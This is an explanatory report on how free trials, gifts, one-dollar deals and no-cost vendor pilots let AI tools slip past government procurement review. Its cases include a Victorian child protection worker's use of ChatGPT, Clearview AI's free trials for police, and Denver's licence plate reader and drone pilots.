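# How free trials, gifts and vendor pilots bring unvetted AI systems into government

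## How governments buy technology, and why a free offer can escape review

In the United States, public agencies get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private companies through public procurement, the process by which a government obtains goods and services from outside suppliers. Before a large purchase, purchasing, legal, security and privacy staff, and sometimes an elected council, examine the product and its terms. A payment or a formal contract usually triggers this procurement review. Vendors also supply AI systems through free trials, no-cost pilots, gifts and one-dollar contracts. An agency that accepts such an offer can be using the system on real people before anyone has tested how often it makes mistakes or whom those mistakes hurt.

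In 2023, for example, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help draft a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, investigated and published its findings in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The worker had typed names and details of the child's situation into the tool. The finished report listed "age-appropriate toys" among the parents' strengths, although the service had received reports that the father had used one of the toys, a doll, for sexual purposes. A legal officer noticed the strange drafting about a week later, and the errors did not change the outcome for the child.

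Anyone with a browser can use ChatGPT, so no buyer or lawyer had to review it first. The department had no rules on when staff could use such tools and no technical block on them. Between July and December 2023, nearly 900 of its employees, almost 13 per cent of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT website. An internal review of one year's cases in the worker's unit found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use, though signs in the wording are weaker evidence than a usage log would be. The regulator, OVIC, ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), later guidance for the whole state public sector, warns that information typed into a public tool will probably leave Victoria, often for places without equivalent privacy law.

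### The six steps of a full purchase

Comparison with a purchase that goes through the full process makes it easier to see what the Victorian department missed. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) describe *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* as the first empirical study of how US cities' purchasing practices shape their use of AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven cities for 60 to 90 minutes each, asking them to describe a typical AI purchase step by step. They compared the answers with the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

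The sample has limits. The researchers began with their own contacts in four cities, who led them to three more, and then asked interviewees to introduce colleagues. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for cities of more than 500,000 people, and Johnson and colleagues warn that large cities' practices probably do not represent those of most local governments. The researchers did not interview vendors or residents, and they did not count purchases. Their conclusion that AI "most often" arrives without a formal competition therefore rests on what employees told them, and nobody yet knows what percentage does.

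Johnson and colleagues divide the full purchasing process into six steps: planning, solicitation, review and award, contract negotiation, legislation and deployment. Planning happens inside the department that wants the tool, where an employee identifies a task for it. At this stage, the only people considering the product may be those who hope to use it.

In a solicitation, the city publicly invites vendors to compete, often through a request for proposals that sets out what the city needs and what a bidder must show. Procurement specialists help run it. This stage is the city's best chance to ask every bidder written questions about training data and test results, and some of the seven cities had begun to do so. They borrowed the questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that shares templates.

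During review and award, a wider group of employees reads the proposals. Liz, a procurement specialist (all names are pseudonyms), showed the researchers a past technology purchase with ten evaluators. Each gave every vendor a score from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators then met, compared scores and chose three vendors to give a live demonstration. IT specialists may join at this point, mostly to check the software's security and its fit with the city's existing systems.

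Lawyers get involved when the contract is negotiated. Steven, a vendor manager, described bargaining over who would pay if somebody sued the city for bias. All seven cities had their own template agreements, covering terms such as minimum data security and the city's ownership of its data. A signed contract can also work against the buyer. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

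Some cities then require legislation, in which the city council votes on the contract. The vote gives residents a chance to hear about a system before officials start using it. The last stage is deployment, when front-line staff start using the product and, if the city has planned for it, someone trains them and monitors the results.

Cities also differ in how much power they give their technology staff over purchases. Jennifer, a privacy manager, works in a city where every employee must "open a ticket" for an IT review before buying new software. In the city where Adrian is IT director, departments such as the police have a tradition of autonomy and don't have to consult IT.

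An AI system can pass through all six steps and still work badly. Cities designed these reviews for ordinary software, and one interviewee admitted that the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" when the team bought a chatbot. Buyers can learn more from a few weeks of supervised use than from a written proposal and a sales demonstration, but cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall. Several employees came to regret the terms they had agreed to after the systems caused harm. An earlier version of the study, *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), describes cities that looked for ways around this. They used short-term contracts, or invited vendors to "hackathon" events under the heading of a request for information, so that staff could try a product before the city committed a large sum or a full year to it.

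### Routes that skip steps

Most of the shortcuts that employees described depend on a cost threshold, the sum below which staff may buy without competition or central review. The rules typically come in tiers. Duchicela, Jaffe and colleagues (2023), in *Are Procurement Thresholds Slowing You Down?*, a guide from Harvard Kennedy School's Government Performance Lab, separate informal purchases from formal ones, which require sealed bids or proposals. For the smallest informal purchases, many governments let an employee pay the supplier directly with a government-issued purchasing card. Some have a middle tier in which staff must collect several price quotes. The thresholds vary widely between cities, as this selection from the guide shows.

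| City | Population (2020) | Lowest tier, under | Formal competition, over | Council review, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkland, Washington | 92,000 | $7,500 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Ann Arbor, Michigan | 123,000 | $3,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 499,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| San Diego, California | 1,385,000 | $25,000 | $150,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Houston, Texas | 2,305,000 | $3,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

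Kirkland and Houston have the same $50,000 threshold, although Houston has 25 times as many people. The numbers are partly outdated, because Houston's come from a manual that the city last revised in 2012.

Software subscriptions cost well below such spending thresholds. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* quotes one chief data officer as saying, "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards." Another interviewee, with years of experience in IT procurement, said that the vast majority of their city's software purchases fell below the threshold for a request for proposals.

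A city can also adopt a contract that another government has already made with the vendor, a practice known as piggybacking. The city gets the same service at the same price without running its own solicitation. Officials like the arrangement because a state has more bargaining power than a city and has already done the compliance work. Unlike with most shortcuts, someone has reviewed the product, but with another government's needs in mind. Cities also often adopt the terms without renegotiating them, so AI clauses in their own contract templates don't bind the vendor.

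An employee can start using a free online service just by opening an account and accepting the vendor's standard terms, as happened in Victoria. Universities, foundations and companies also donate AI systems. Johnson and colleagues found that in many cities donations, like free services, fell below the price threshold for review because they cost nothing. Vendors also add AI features to software that agencies already have under contract. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) report one such case in *AI Procurement Checklists*, drawn from their conversations with officials in several countries. An agency had bought a case management system for welfare claims, and it turned out that the system used AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw the claims. Because nobody had planned to buy AI, the extra checks for AI never began.

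Staff take these routes to save time and are seldom trying to hide anything. A procurement director recalled an employee who had already settled on the "best partner" for a project and saw no sense in a competition that would take months. Duchicela and colleagues write that, where thresholds are low, staff who find the formal process a burden look for exceptions and may avoid competition altogether. Tightening the rules for every small purchase could therefore lead staff to make more purchases without oversight.

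### Why price sorts purchases, and where it fails

Governments have a sensible reason for tying review to money. A procurement office cannot examine everything, so thresholds "triage risk", as a procurement director called Olivia put it, by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. This works tolerably well for ordinary goods, because a city that buys bad pencils loses roughly the price of the pencils. Duchicela and colleagues report that when Ann Arbor's voters raised the threshold for council review from $25,000 to $75,000, the council had 40 per cent fewer purchases to vote on, but the purchases it no longer reviewed made up only 4 per cent of the total value of city contracts.

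*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, by the economist Rodrigo Carril, finds that contracts under heavier scrutiny perform worse afterwards and that scrutiny discourages some purchases altogether. Carril's model puts the best threshold for this scrutiny well above the current one, because the rules prevent only modest waste compared with the cost of complying with them. This is evidence against requiring a full solicitation for every small AI purchase. However, the finding concerns waste and compliance costs, and does not address how a city should handle a cheap product that harms people other than the buyer.

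AI systems are often products of that kind. The price of a licence does not reliably reflect how many people's cases the system affects or what happens to them when it is wrong. The Victorian worker's tool cost far less than any threshold, but its output went to a court deciding whether a child could safely live at home. Zick and colleagues single out pilots, which tend to fall below the value threshold because they are small by design. They describe a city's parking study in a neighbourhood with a history of over-policing, where the vendor filmed the area and analysed the footage with AI. The study covered a single city square, which kept it below the threshold, and it did not go through the full procurement process.

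A low price can also hide what an agency gives in return. Adrian recalled an employee who had used a free transcription tool without proper consent to data collection. The vendor could have used residents' information, or more sensitive government business, to improve its models. General-purpose tools add another difficulty because employees can use the same free chatbot to tidy up a memo and to help write a risk assessment. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments by the same research team, observes that cost no longer keeps government employees from using AI. When software was expensive, the need for a budget line gave agencies a rough way to notice new tools.

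How much this matters depends on the city. In Adrian's city, technology purchases below the threshold do not pass through any central office, so the IT department often learns of them only after a department has made them. Individual employees there can start using free and cheap AI tools without telling anyone. In another city, one employee assured the interviewers that the city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said that it had.

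In the city where an IT manager called Mari works, "anything involving a company or vendor" goes through a central procurement review, whatever the price. She told Johnson and colleagues that even a donated product comes with a contract and a written description of the work. This is good evidence that a government can review free products if it chooses to. It is weaker evidence that the review catches everything, because the researchers did not audit it and such a rule depends on someone reporting the offer. A company that donates a camera network has to deal with city officials, but an employee can sign up for a chatbot at home without contacting anyone at the city. Three of the seven cities had also set up a separate AI review that could cover free tools.

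### When "free" counts as a purchase in law

Adrian's city and Mari's city in effect define procurement differently, and official definitions vary too. Johnson and colleagues note that the US federal definition stresses competitive purchasing and so implies that money changes hands. New York City's definition covers every function involved in obtaining goods and services, with or without payment.

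US federal agencies face a separate restriction on free help. Under section 1342 of title 31 of the US Code, a government officer or employee "may not accept voluntary services" except in emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. In 1990 Congress excluded from that exception regular government functions whose suspension would not imminently threaten life or property. Taken literally, the ban would seem to stop an agency from letting a vendor set up and run an AI system for free.

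Decisions of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, generally allow an agency to accept free services if the provider has agreed in writing and in advance not to charge for them, unless a statute fixes the pay for the work. The decisions call these gratuitous services and distinguish them from voluntary services, which someone provides without an agreement and might later bill for. The written agreement is meant to protect the budget that Congress has set, and it need not mention accuracy, bias or the people on whom the agency will use the product.

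The text of Section 1342 also covers only services, not donated equipment, and it applies only to the federal and District of Columbia governments. For a police department in Ohio or California, any similar restriction would have to come from state or local law.

In the EU and the UK, the duty to hold a competition depends partly on whether the supplier gets anything in return. The EU's main procurement statute, Directive 2014/24/EU, defines public contracts as written contracts "for pecuniary interest", and the UK's Procurement Act 2023 uses the same phrase. Both apply their full rules only above a minimum value. The duty therefore does not cover a product that a company gives away for nothing in return. Mixed arrangements are harder to classify because the return need not be cash. An agency that promises to buy later, or gives the company access to valuable data in exchange, may have made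 a contract for pecuniary interest even though it has received no invoice.

These legal tests apply in the same way whatever the product does. The American rule protects control over public money, and the European definition identifies which contracts must be open to competition. Both treat a free system that ranks benefit claimants the same as one that schedules meeting rooms.

### An invented example

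A hypothetical case shows how a free period and an annual threshold combine. Suppose a city has a $50,000 threshold for formal competition and council review, as Kirkland and Houston do. A vendor offers the housing office an AI system that ranks applicants for emergency rent aid, free for the first six months and $40,000 a year after that.

For the first six months the office spends nothing, so no threshold applies. In the seventh month the head of the office buys a one-year subscription for $40,000, which is $10,000 below the threshold, and then renews it four times. The office pays $200,000 over the five years, four times the threshold, but no single purchase crosses it. If the vendor had asked for $200,000 for five years at the start, the city would have had to invite competitors, score their proposals, negotiate a contract and put it to the council.

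In a city with a middle tier, a $40,000 purchase would still require a few price quotes, but these wouldn't show how well each product ranks applicants. A rule that counts expected renewals would matter more, because it would make the first subscription a $200,000 purchase, which has to go to competition. Even then, the review would begin in the seventh month, after the office had used the rankings on half a year's applicants.

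The sums are realistic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US group that campaigns against police surveillance, gives the example of Sumner, Washington, where a $50,000 grant paid for the first year of a licence plate reader system. These systems use a network of cameras to record passing vehicles' number plates and make them searchable. After the first year, the city owed roughly $39,000 a year. Sumner's free year was funded by a grant, while the invented city's came from the vendor, but the effect on the budget was much the same.

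### Four kinds of offer

People call many different arrangements "free" or "a pilot", so the label is little help in telling them apart. It is more useful to ask who accepted the offer, what that person signed and what is supposed to happen when the arrangement ends.

A free account is the least formal arrangement. One employee signs up, often for a time-limited trial, and the vendor's standard terms are the only agreement. The employer may not know. Examples include the Victorian worker's use of ChatGPT and the trial accounts that the facial recognition company Clearview AI gave to individual police officers.

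In a pilot, the agency itself agrees to use a system in a limited way before deciding whether to adopt it. A department head or police chief usually makes that choice, and there may be a written agreement with an end date. People outside the agency may still not hear about it. EFF reports that in many places, trials of police technology do not trigger the usual requirement to go before decision-makers outside the department. Pilots can also cost money, and one city in the study by Johnson and colleagues ran a generative AI pilot for $5. The reason to run a pilot is to decide whether to adopt the system, and an agency that has not settled beforehand what it wants to find out has little basis for that decision.

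A gift is a product, or the money to buy one, that an agency receives from a vendor, a foundation or a private donor. Unlike a pilot, a gift need not lead to any decision, because the agency can keep what it has. The donor may not be the vendor. When a police foundation pays for a department's cameras, the company makes an ordinary sale and the department spends nothing.

In a nominal-price deal, the agency pays a token sum, such as one dollar, for a product that normally costs far more. The payment makes the deal an ordinary purchase under a contract, but the price is thousands of dollars below the lowest threshold in the table above. Unlike a free account, a contract lets the agency's lawyers set terms on data, testing and liability, if someone sends it to them before the agency signs.

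## Free accounts given to individual officers

When a police officer opens a free account with a work email address, nobody else at the agency compares rival products, reads the terms or decides which cases the software can be used on. The best-documented free accounts came from Clearview AI, a New York facial recognition company that marketed free trials to thousands of police officers and other public employees between 2018 and early 2020.

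Clearview's product is a search engine for faces. The company copies photographs from public web pages, including social media, without asking the people in them. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), software converts each face into a vector, a list of 512 numbers that represents its features. When an officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, the software computes a vector for it, compares that vector with the stored ones, and shows the officer the matching images, each with a link to its original page. The database held more than 3 billion images in 2021, and Clearview now says it holds more than 50 billion.

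### How Clearview recruited users

Most of the trials gave an officer unlimited searches for 30 days. BuzzFeed News, a US news outlet, obtained many of Clearview's emails to police through public records requests for an investigation published in April 2021. Clearview promised officers in Lakeland, Florida, "no strings attached", and encouraged users to try the app on friends and relatives. In January 2020 it suggested that a New York officer take a selfie or search for a celebrity, as BuzzFeed News found in a later set of documents. Clearview told other recipients that searching was "a numbers game" and that they should try to reach 100 searches.

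Software companies such as Slack and Dropbox sell in a similar way, by giving the product to individual employees, who get used to it and then press their employer to pay. A bad trial of a messaging app wastes some of the office's time, but an officer who tests facial recognition on a friend or a suspect sends an image of that person's face to a private company, and a wrong match can draw an innocent person into an investigation.

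BuzzFeed News found, using Clearview search data from a confidential source, that more than 7,000 people at about 1,800 publicly funded US organisations had used the app to run almost 340,000 searches. Besides police, the users included staff of public schools and of Washington State's Department of Fish and Wildlife. In August 2021, BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* reported another 88 organisations in 24 other countries, with nearly 14,000 searches.

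BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* describes the limits of the data. They end in February 2020, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed them. The reporters found misspelled names and agencies listed in the wrong state. The total is not a count of investigations, because some searches were only tests, or of free accounts, because the data include paying customers. An agency's presence on the list does not prove that it used the product or that its managers approved.

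The reporters asked all the US bodies about their use of Clearview. Of these, 337 confirmed it, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not reply. Some of the denials may be wrong, because 69 bodies first told the reporters that nobody had used Clearview and then discovered that somebody had. Officials at 34 bodies said they had found employees using it without approval.

### What managers knew

A police captain in Chula Vista, California, told BuzzFeed News that officers "can't sign up for something like that on their own". After a more thorough search, he found that a few had signed up for Clearview in 2019 and used it to investigate threats against schools. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long free trial. The city of Alameda, California, banned facial recognition in December 2019, but its police kept using Clearview until at least February 2020 without city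 officials' knowledge.

The New York City Police Department, the largest in the country, signed a nondisclosure agreement and a vendor contract with Clearview for a test from December 2018 to March 2019. Two days before the signing, a deputy inspector asked Clearview for a log of every search, with the case number and the officer's name, to prevent misuse. The department did not buy the product when the test ended, but officers kept opening individual trial accounts for at least another 11 months. Yet in early 2020 the department told BuzzFeed News that it had no relationship with Clearview, "formally or informally".

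Weiss (2020) reports that seven police officers in London, Ontario, had trial accounts for Clearview after seeing it at training courses and seminars. One used it in an investigation, while others searched for themselves or for public figures. The police at first said nobody had used Clearview. The chief, Stephen Williams, later acknowledged that individual officers were not prepared to fully review the technology. The administrators who would normally have overseen such a review never heard about the trials.

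At least five officers of Victoria Police, in Australia, signed up for free Clearview AI accounts from late 2019. According to iTnews' *Victoria Police admits officers trialled Clearview AI facial recognition tool*, the force had denied any use before an IT consultant obtained emails about it under freedom of information law. It then stressed that it had "no commercial or formal agreements" with the company, because the trial was free. That may well have been true, and it helps explain why no contract review took place.

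The Australian Federal Police similarly said that it had made no formal procurement arrangements. Ten members of a centre it leads to counter child exploitation had registered for trials of Clearview AI, according to iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI*. They kept no records of their access, or of many of the files they uploaded. Nobody outside the centre's command knew that they had used Clearview, so press officers denied it. Even the centre's coordinator of operations had to email colleagues to ask who had approved the software.

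### From a trial to live cases

Police at the University of Illinois Chicago used a free trial of Clearview in two real investigations and then bought it. The journalist Macaraniag describes police reports from February and March 2019 in *‘Don’t stop at one search’*. In the earlier case, a theft of $1,000 worth of tools, Clearview matched the suspect to a 2016 mugshot. In the other, an armed robbery of a pair of trainers, an officer searched with stills from a Facebook page. The results led to another page, where the suspect wore a sweatshirt that matched one in surveillance footage. Neither case led to charges.

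In August 2019 the department paid $2,500 for a year's subscription. That is less than the lowest cost threshold among the five cities compared earlier, although a state university has its own purchasing rules. That month a Clearview employee wrote to a lieutenant that it was great to hear of the department's "success solving cases". The officers had learned that the software could produce useful leads, but they could not learn from two cases how often it would produce wrong ones.

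### What the regulators decided

Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigated Clearview with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. In February 2021 they found that the company had collected images of Canadians' faces unlawfully, without consent and for a purpose that no reasonable person would consider appropriate. Clearview had argued that it had barely operated in Canada, since only the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had paid. The regulators counted 48 accounts and thousands of searches, and concluded that the free trials existed "for the express purpose of enticing the purchase of accounts". iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds* reports that Australia's regulator used almost the same words in its ruling against the company. The regulators therefore treated the free trials as commercial activity, although police forces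 had cited the lack of payment as evidence that they had no arrangement with Clearview.

In a second Australian ruling, in December 2021, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner found that the federal police had broken a government privacy code by using Clearview without a privacy impact assessment, a written study of what a project will do with personal information (OAIC, 2021). The force had uploaded images of suspects and victims without assessing the product's accuracy, its security or the risk of sending the images to a company overseas. The code requires an assessment for every project with a high privacy risk, whatever its price. It therefore covered the free trial, but the force had no reliable system for noticing that a trial had begun.

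The federal police restricted free online trials and made one person at the centre responsible for evaluating software. The commissioner was not satisfied that this would prevent a repeat, and ordered an independent review and new training. Biometric Update reports that in February 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into Auror, a New Zealand crime intelligence platform, after concerns about the same force's use of it. The inquiry suggests that the first case did not settle the matter, though it is not a finding.

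The regulators had less success with Clearview itself. The company left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation, but rejected the findings and did not commit to deleting Canadians' images. Australia's regulator ordered the company to stop collecting images there and to delete those it had. *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach* reports that the regulator later decided against further action, although it remained unclear whether the company had complied. Sweden's regulator instead fined the user, the national police authority, $290,000 over a test that the authority said it had neither known about nor approved.

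### How accurate was the software?

The regulators decided these cases under privacy law, and none of them tested how often Clearview was wrong. Officers had no independent results during the trials. The company told them that its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups". It also claimed 98 per cent accuracy in searches of a million faces, using a test set from the University of Washington, which had never verified the figure. Clearview's own database was about 3,000 times as large, and each additional face increases the chance that a stranger will resemble the person in the photo.

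Clearview also commissioned a panel to test the product, and the panel reported 100 per cent accuracy. The company said the test followed a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), but the ACLU complained that the study was "misleading". The Canadian regulators did not take a side but noted that few researchers could examine the technology.

There is little evidence from users about the app's accuracy. According to emails sent to the New York police, the "hit rate" averaged 48 per cent over 18 days in spring 2019, apparently meaning the share of searches that returned at least one match. This does not measure accuracy, because it counts wrong matches as hits and correct "no match" results as failures. In early 2020 a person with access to the app ran more than 30 searches for BuzzFeed News, some of them with computer-generated faces. The app matched two of those faces, a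 woman and a girl of colour, to real people. This showed that it could produce false matches, but there were too few searches to estimate an error rate.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has now independently tested Clearview's algorithm, and the company claims more than 99 per cent accuracy "across all demographics". In a footnote to a 2026 sales document, Clearview limits the claim to particular categories of a June 2024 test, which used mugshots, visa photographs, webcam images and pictures taken at borders. None of the listed categories consists of surveillance footage. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, had told BuzzFeed News that such footage was often too poor for Clearview to find a robbery suspect, and the company warns in its terms that performance in real conditions can differ from test results. The NIST results are much better evidence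 than officers had in 2019, but they do not measure how well a particular department will do with its own photographs.

### The case for the trials

Officers had reasons to try the product. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, said Clearview had helped in cases involving child predators, and the RCMP credited it with the rescue of two children. Members of the Australian child exploitation centre argued that the risks of a limited trial were manageable and that the need to remove children from harm outweighed them. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, has defended the product as more accurate than eyewitnesses, whose mistakes have contributed to many wrongful convictions.

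Free use also kept some departments from wasting money. Two officers in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches before their department decided not to buy. Police in Texarkana, Texas, stopped using Clearview after a few months because of doubts about reliability and privacy. However, an officer testing the tool informally notices when a search returns nothing but may not notice when it returns the wrong person, because a convincing lookalike can look like a correct match. In one theft case in Forest Park, Illinois, Clearview correctly identified the suspect, a Black woman, but also matched her photo with three other Black people who had nothing to do with the crime.

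The RCMP's records allow a rare check on the claim that officers used Clearview for serious cases. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), the force had two paid licences, both at its child exploitation centre, and 17 trial accounts. The force first told the commissioner, wrongly, that it had not used Clearview. It later reported 78 uses, but Clearview's records contained 521 searches. The commissioner could link about 6 per cent of those searches to identifying victims, and the force could not account for about 85 per cent.

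The RCMP said that one use might involve several searches, for instance with photos of the same child at different ages. The commissioner thought this was possible but did not accept that it explained the searches. Many of the searches may have served a good purpose, but without records the RCMP could not show this. The company had more information about the officers' searches than the RCMP did.

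Clearview later required officers to get a supervisor's consent. Its sign-up form, quoted by Tuccille (2021) in *Cops Are Using Facial Recognition Technology More Than Previously Revealed*, made applicants declare that they had "received authorization from your supervisor". The company added this requirement after March 2020, so it did not apply to any of the searches in BuzzFeed News's data. It is better than nothing, since an officer without permission would have to lie to get an account. But a supervisor's permission does not replace a privacy study or an accuracy test, and supervisors could give it without telling anyone qualified to do either.

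### The North Port order form

Clearview's current paperwork is more formal. In August 2026, the City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026) announced that the Florida city planned to buy the software under a sole-source contract, which an agency awards without competition on the grounds that only one vendor fits. The notice does not confirm that the purchase went ahead. The attached order form is a renewal for an existing customer, so it does not show how the city first obtained the product.

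The form covers two years from October 2026. The city would pay $11,400 for the first year, after a 60 per cent discount, and $28,500 for the second. City staff estimated the value at $11,400 in the notice, although the two payments total $39,900. The city can leave before the second year if it lacks the funds and gives 90 days' notice. After two years, the subscription renews annually unless either side gives 30 days' notice.

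By signing, the customer confirms that it "has completed all required internal procurement procedures and approvals". Clearview has good reason to ask for this because it cannot easily check. The clause also makes the customer answerable for any review it skipped. A city whose rules do not require an accuracy test can sign truthfully without running one. Under the attached terms, Clearview does not guarantee accuracy and leaves the customer to verify the results.

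Those terms apply from the first use of the product, including use on a free trial. An order placed through a trial account counts as an order form, and the customer warrants that whoever signs one has the authority to make a contract. An officer who opens an account may therefore be making a promise on behalf of a city without the city's knowledge, though a court might not enforce it. In other ways the terms are stricter than the 2019 offers. Users must first complete training, and each agency must name an administrator who approves users and can inspect their searches.

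### Unapproved chatbots

Public employees now open accounts with general-purpose chatbots in much the same way, but they don't need a police email address or a vendor's invitation. Smart Cities Dive reports that in a Gallup survey from late 2025, 43 per cent of US public-sector employees said they used AI at least a few times a year, and 37 per cent said their organisation had a clear AI strategy. The 43 per cent includes people who use tools their employer has approved.

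About 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, compared with 34 per cent of professionals across all the industries surveyed. The 27 per cent figure appears in *Shadow AI in government*, an article by Butler (2026), who works for Thomson Reuters' research institute. *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), a FedScoop news report on federal AI contracts, attributes the figure to a Thomson Reuters study.

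Butler drew on Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), for which the company surveyed 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, across 62 countries, in March and April 2026. Government staff were only part of the sample. The 27 per cent describes government lawyers, auditors and similar professionals in many countries, so it is a poor guide to how many police officers or caseworkers do the same. It also depends on people admitting to something their employer has not allowed, so the true share in this group could be higher.

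Butler says staff use unapproved tools mainly because new software is slow to get approved while free tools are available immediately, and warns that outright bans tend to make staff hide their use. The Alameda police, who kept using Clearview after their city banned facial recognition, fit that pattern. Butler recommends technical limits on unapproved tools, as long as staff get approved ones that meet the same need. California's Department of Justice blocked Clearview's website on its employees' devices after BuzzFeed News told it about their Clearview accounts. Blocking chatbots on work devices doesn't stop employees from using them on personal phones.

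## No-cost pilots agreed by police departments

When a police department agrees to a no-cost pilot, a senior official makes the decision, so the department can set rules and train staff beforehand. Managers could not do that when officers opened Clearview accounts without telling them. Unlike a buyer, the department has not yet committed to paying.

Vendors now offer such pilots for drones that fly to emergency calls ahead of patrol cars, a practice that police call "drone as first responder". Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that also sells licence plate readers, is providing Fort Worth, Texas, with two drones free for one year, according to GovTech's *Drone Program Gives Fort Worth Police ‘Eyes in the Sky’* (2026). Nashville's police borrowed three drones from Skydio, a California manufacturer, for up to 45 days of flying, DroneXL (2026) reports.

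### Who can approve a pilot

A free pilot usually has a written contract with a price of zero, so it often doesn't need a vote by elected officials. In Denver, Colorado, the city council must approve contracts above $500,000, according to Denver7, a local television station. The mayor or the police can sign a free contract without a council vote, regardless of how many residents it affects.

In July 2026, the Minneapolis city council considered a free 75-day trial of Skydio drones. MPR News (2026) reports that residents filled an overflow room and sent in 165 pages of comments, most of them opposed to the trial. The council split 6–6, which defeated the proposal, according to sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026).

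Los Angeles has a third arrangement, in which an appointed Board of Police Commissioners oversees the police department and can approve a pilot. The elected council may take over the decision, but it needs ten of its 15 votes to send the matter back, so a 9–6 vote against a pilot did not stop it. A tie was enough to stop the Minneapolis pilot because its supporters needed a majority to start it.

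A surveillance ordinance, where a city has one, can require public approval before police use such equipment at any price.

### Denver's licence plate readers

Denver installed 111 Flock cameras at 70 intersections in 2024 for an eight-month pilot, GovTech reports. The next year, Mayor Mike Johnston's office proposed a two-year extension for $666,000. Many residents objected, partly because they feared that federal immigration officers would get the data. Johnston's office then asked the council to reject the proposal, and the council did so unanimously in May 2025.

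Johnston kept the cameras running by extending the contract twice without a council vote, while a task force of officials and outside groups worked on rules for surveillance technology. The second extension, announced on 22 October 2025, was free and ran for five months, to 31 March 2026. The Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor extends Flock contract despite privacy concerns* (2025) reports that the extension's stated purpose was to evaluate strict new limits on the data. Other police agencies had to sign an agreement with Denver before they could search the data, and Flock would owe $100,000 for any improper release.

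Councilman Kevin Flynn, a member of the task force, welcomed the limits. His colleague Sarah Parady said that Johnston had negotiated in secret and that Flock had always offered a version of its product without wide data sharing. Colorado Politics (2025) also raised the concern that accepting "free services" from a company that hoped for a contract might violate the city's ethics guidelines.

The new terms made it possible to check whether Flock and the police obeyed the data-sharing rules, but they did not include a count of how often the cameras misread a plate. Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock* (2026) reports that police credited the readers with helping to recover more than 400 stolen cars and 60 firearms, and had used them in 16 homicide investigations in 2025, more than 40 per cent of that year's total. Those are serious benefits if the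 cameras were responsible for them, but the figures do not show how many cases detectives would have solved anyway, or how many drivers officers stopped by mistake.

In February 2026 the city auditor refused to countersign the contract, citing "a risk of liability for the city". Days later Johnston dropped Flock, saying he had heard the community. He chose Axon, which already supplied the department's body cameras and Tasers. On 31 March the council voted 7 to 6 to approve a one-year, $150,000 contract for 50 Axon readers, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). Flock's cameras came down the same day, at least ten months after the council's earlier refusal.

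Johnston's office took the Axon contract to the council, although its price was far below $500,000. According to a letter from Denver Surveillance Task Force members and community organizations, council members received the text only five days before a committee vote, and the task force received it later. The signatories called the new readers "untested" and asked the council to vote no.

### Denver's drone trials

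While the mayor and the council argued about cameras, the police department agreed to two free drone pilots. It signed a one-year contract with Flock on 11 August 2025, according to Ground News' *Denver quietly signs contract with Flock to fly AI drones* (2025), which summarises a report by the TV station 9NEWS. In October it signed a six-month contract with Skydio, which works with Axon, for up to four drones. Both companies advertise drones that use AI to fly themselves, and Skydio's also use AI to track people and cars.

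The fullest account is a Denver Post report reposted by Caribbean Focus. Flynn and fellow council member Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez sat on the surveillance task force, but neither had heard of the Skydio pilot until the newspaper told them. Gonzales-Gutierrez acknowledged the police did not need the council's permission. The city's Citizen Oversight Board had discussed drones with the department for two years, but its chair, Julia Richman, said nobody had mentioned autonomous flight or a role for outside companies.

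From 15 October to early December, two Skydio drones made 297 flights. Of these, 199 were to calls for service and 82 were for training. Seven more were over events, all on the day of a "No Kings" political rally. On calls, the drones arrived before patrol officers 88 per cent of the time. Police made 22 arrests, but the most common outcome was that they could not find an incident or the suspect had gone.

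In 80 of the 199 calls, the drone was the only police response. In one that a reporter watched, a caller had described a man breaking into a car with a crowbar. The officer flying the drone saw several people at the car's window, decided that someone had probably locked their keys inside, and told dispatchers not to send anyone. Richman thought this could be a good outcome because it avoided a confrontation that might have ended in a shooting, but nobody went to check. The department can count the patrol trips it saved, but it cannot learn from those calls alone how often the officer at the screen was wrong.

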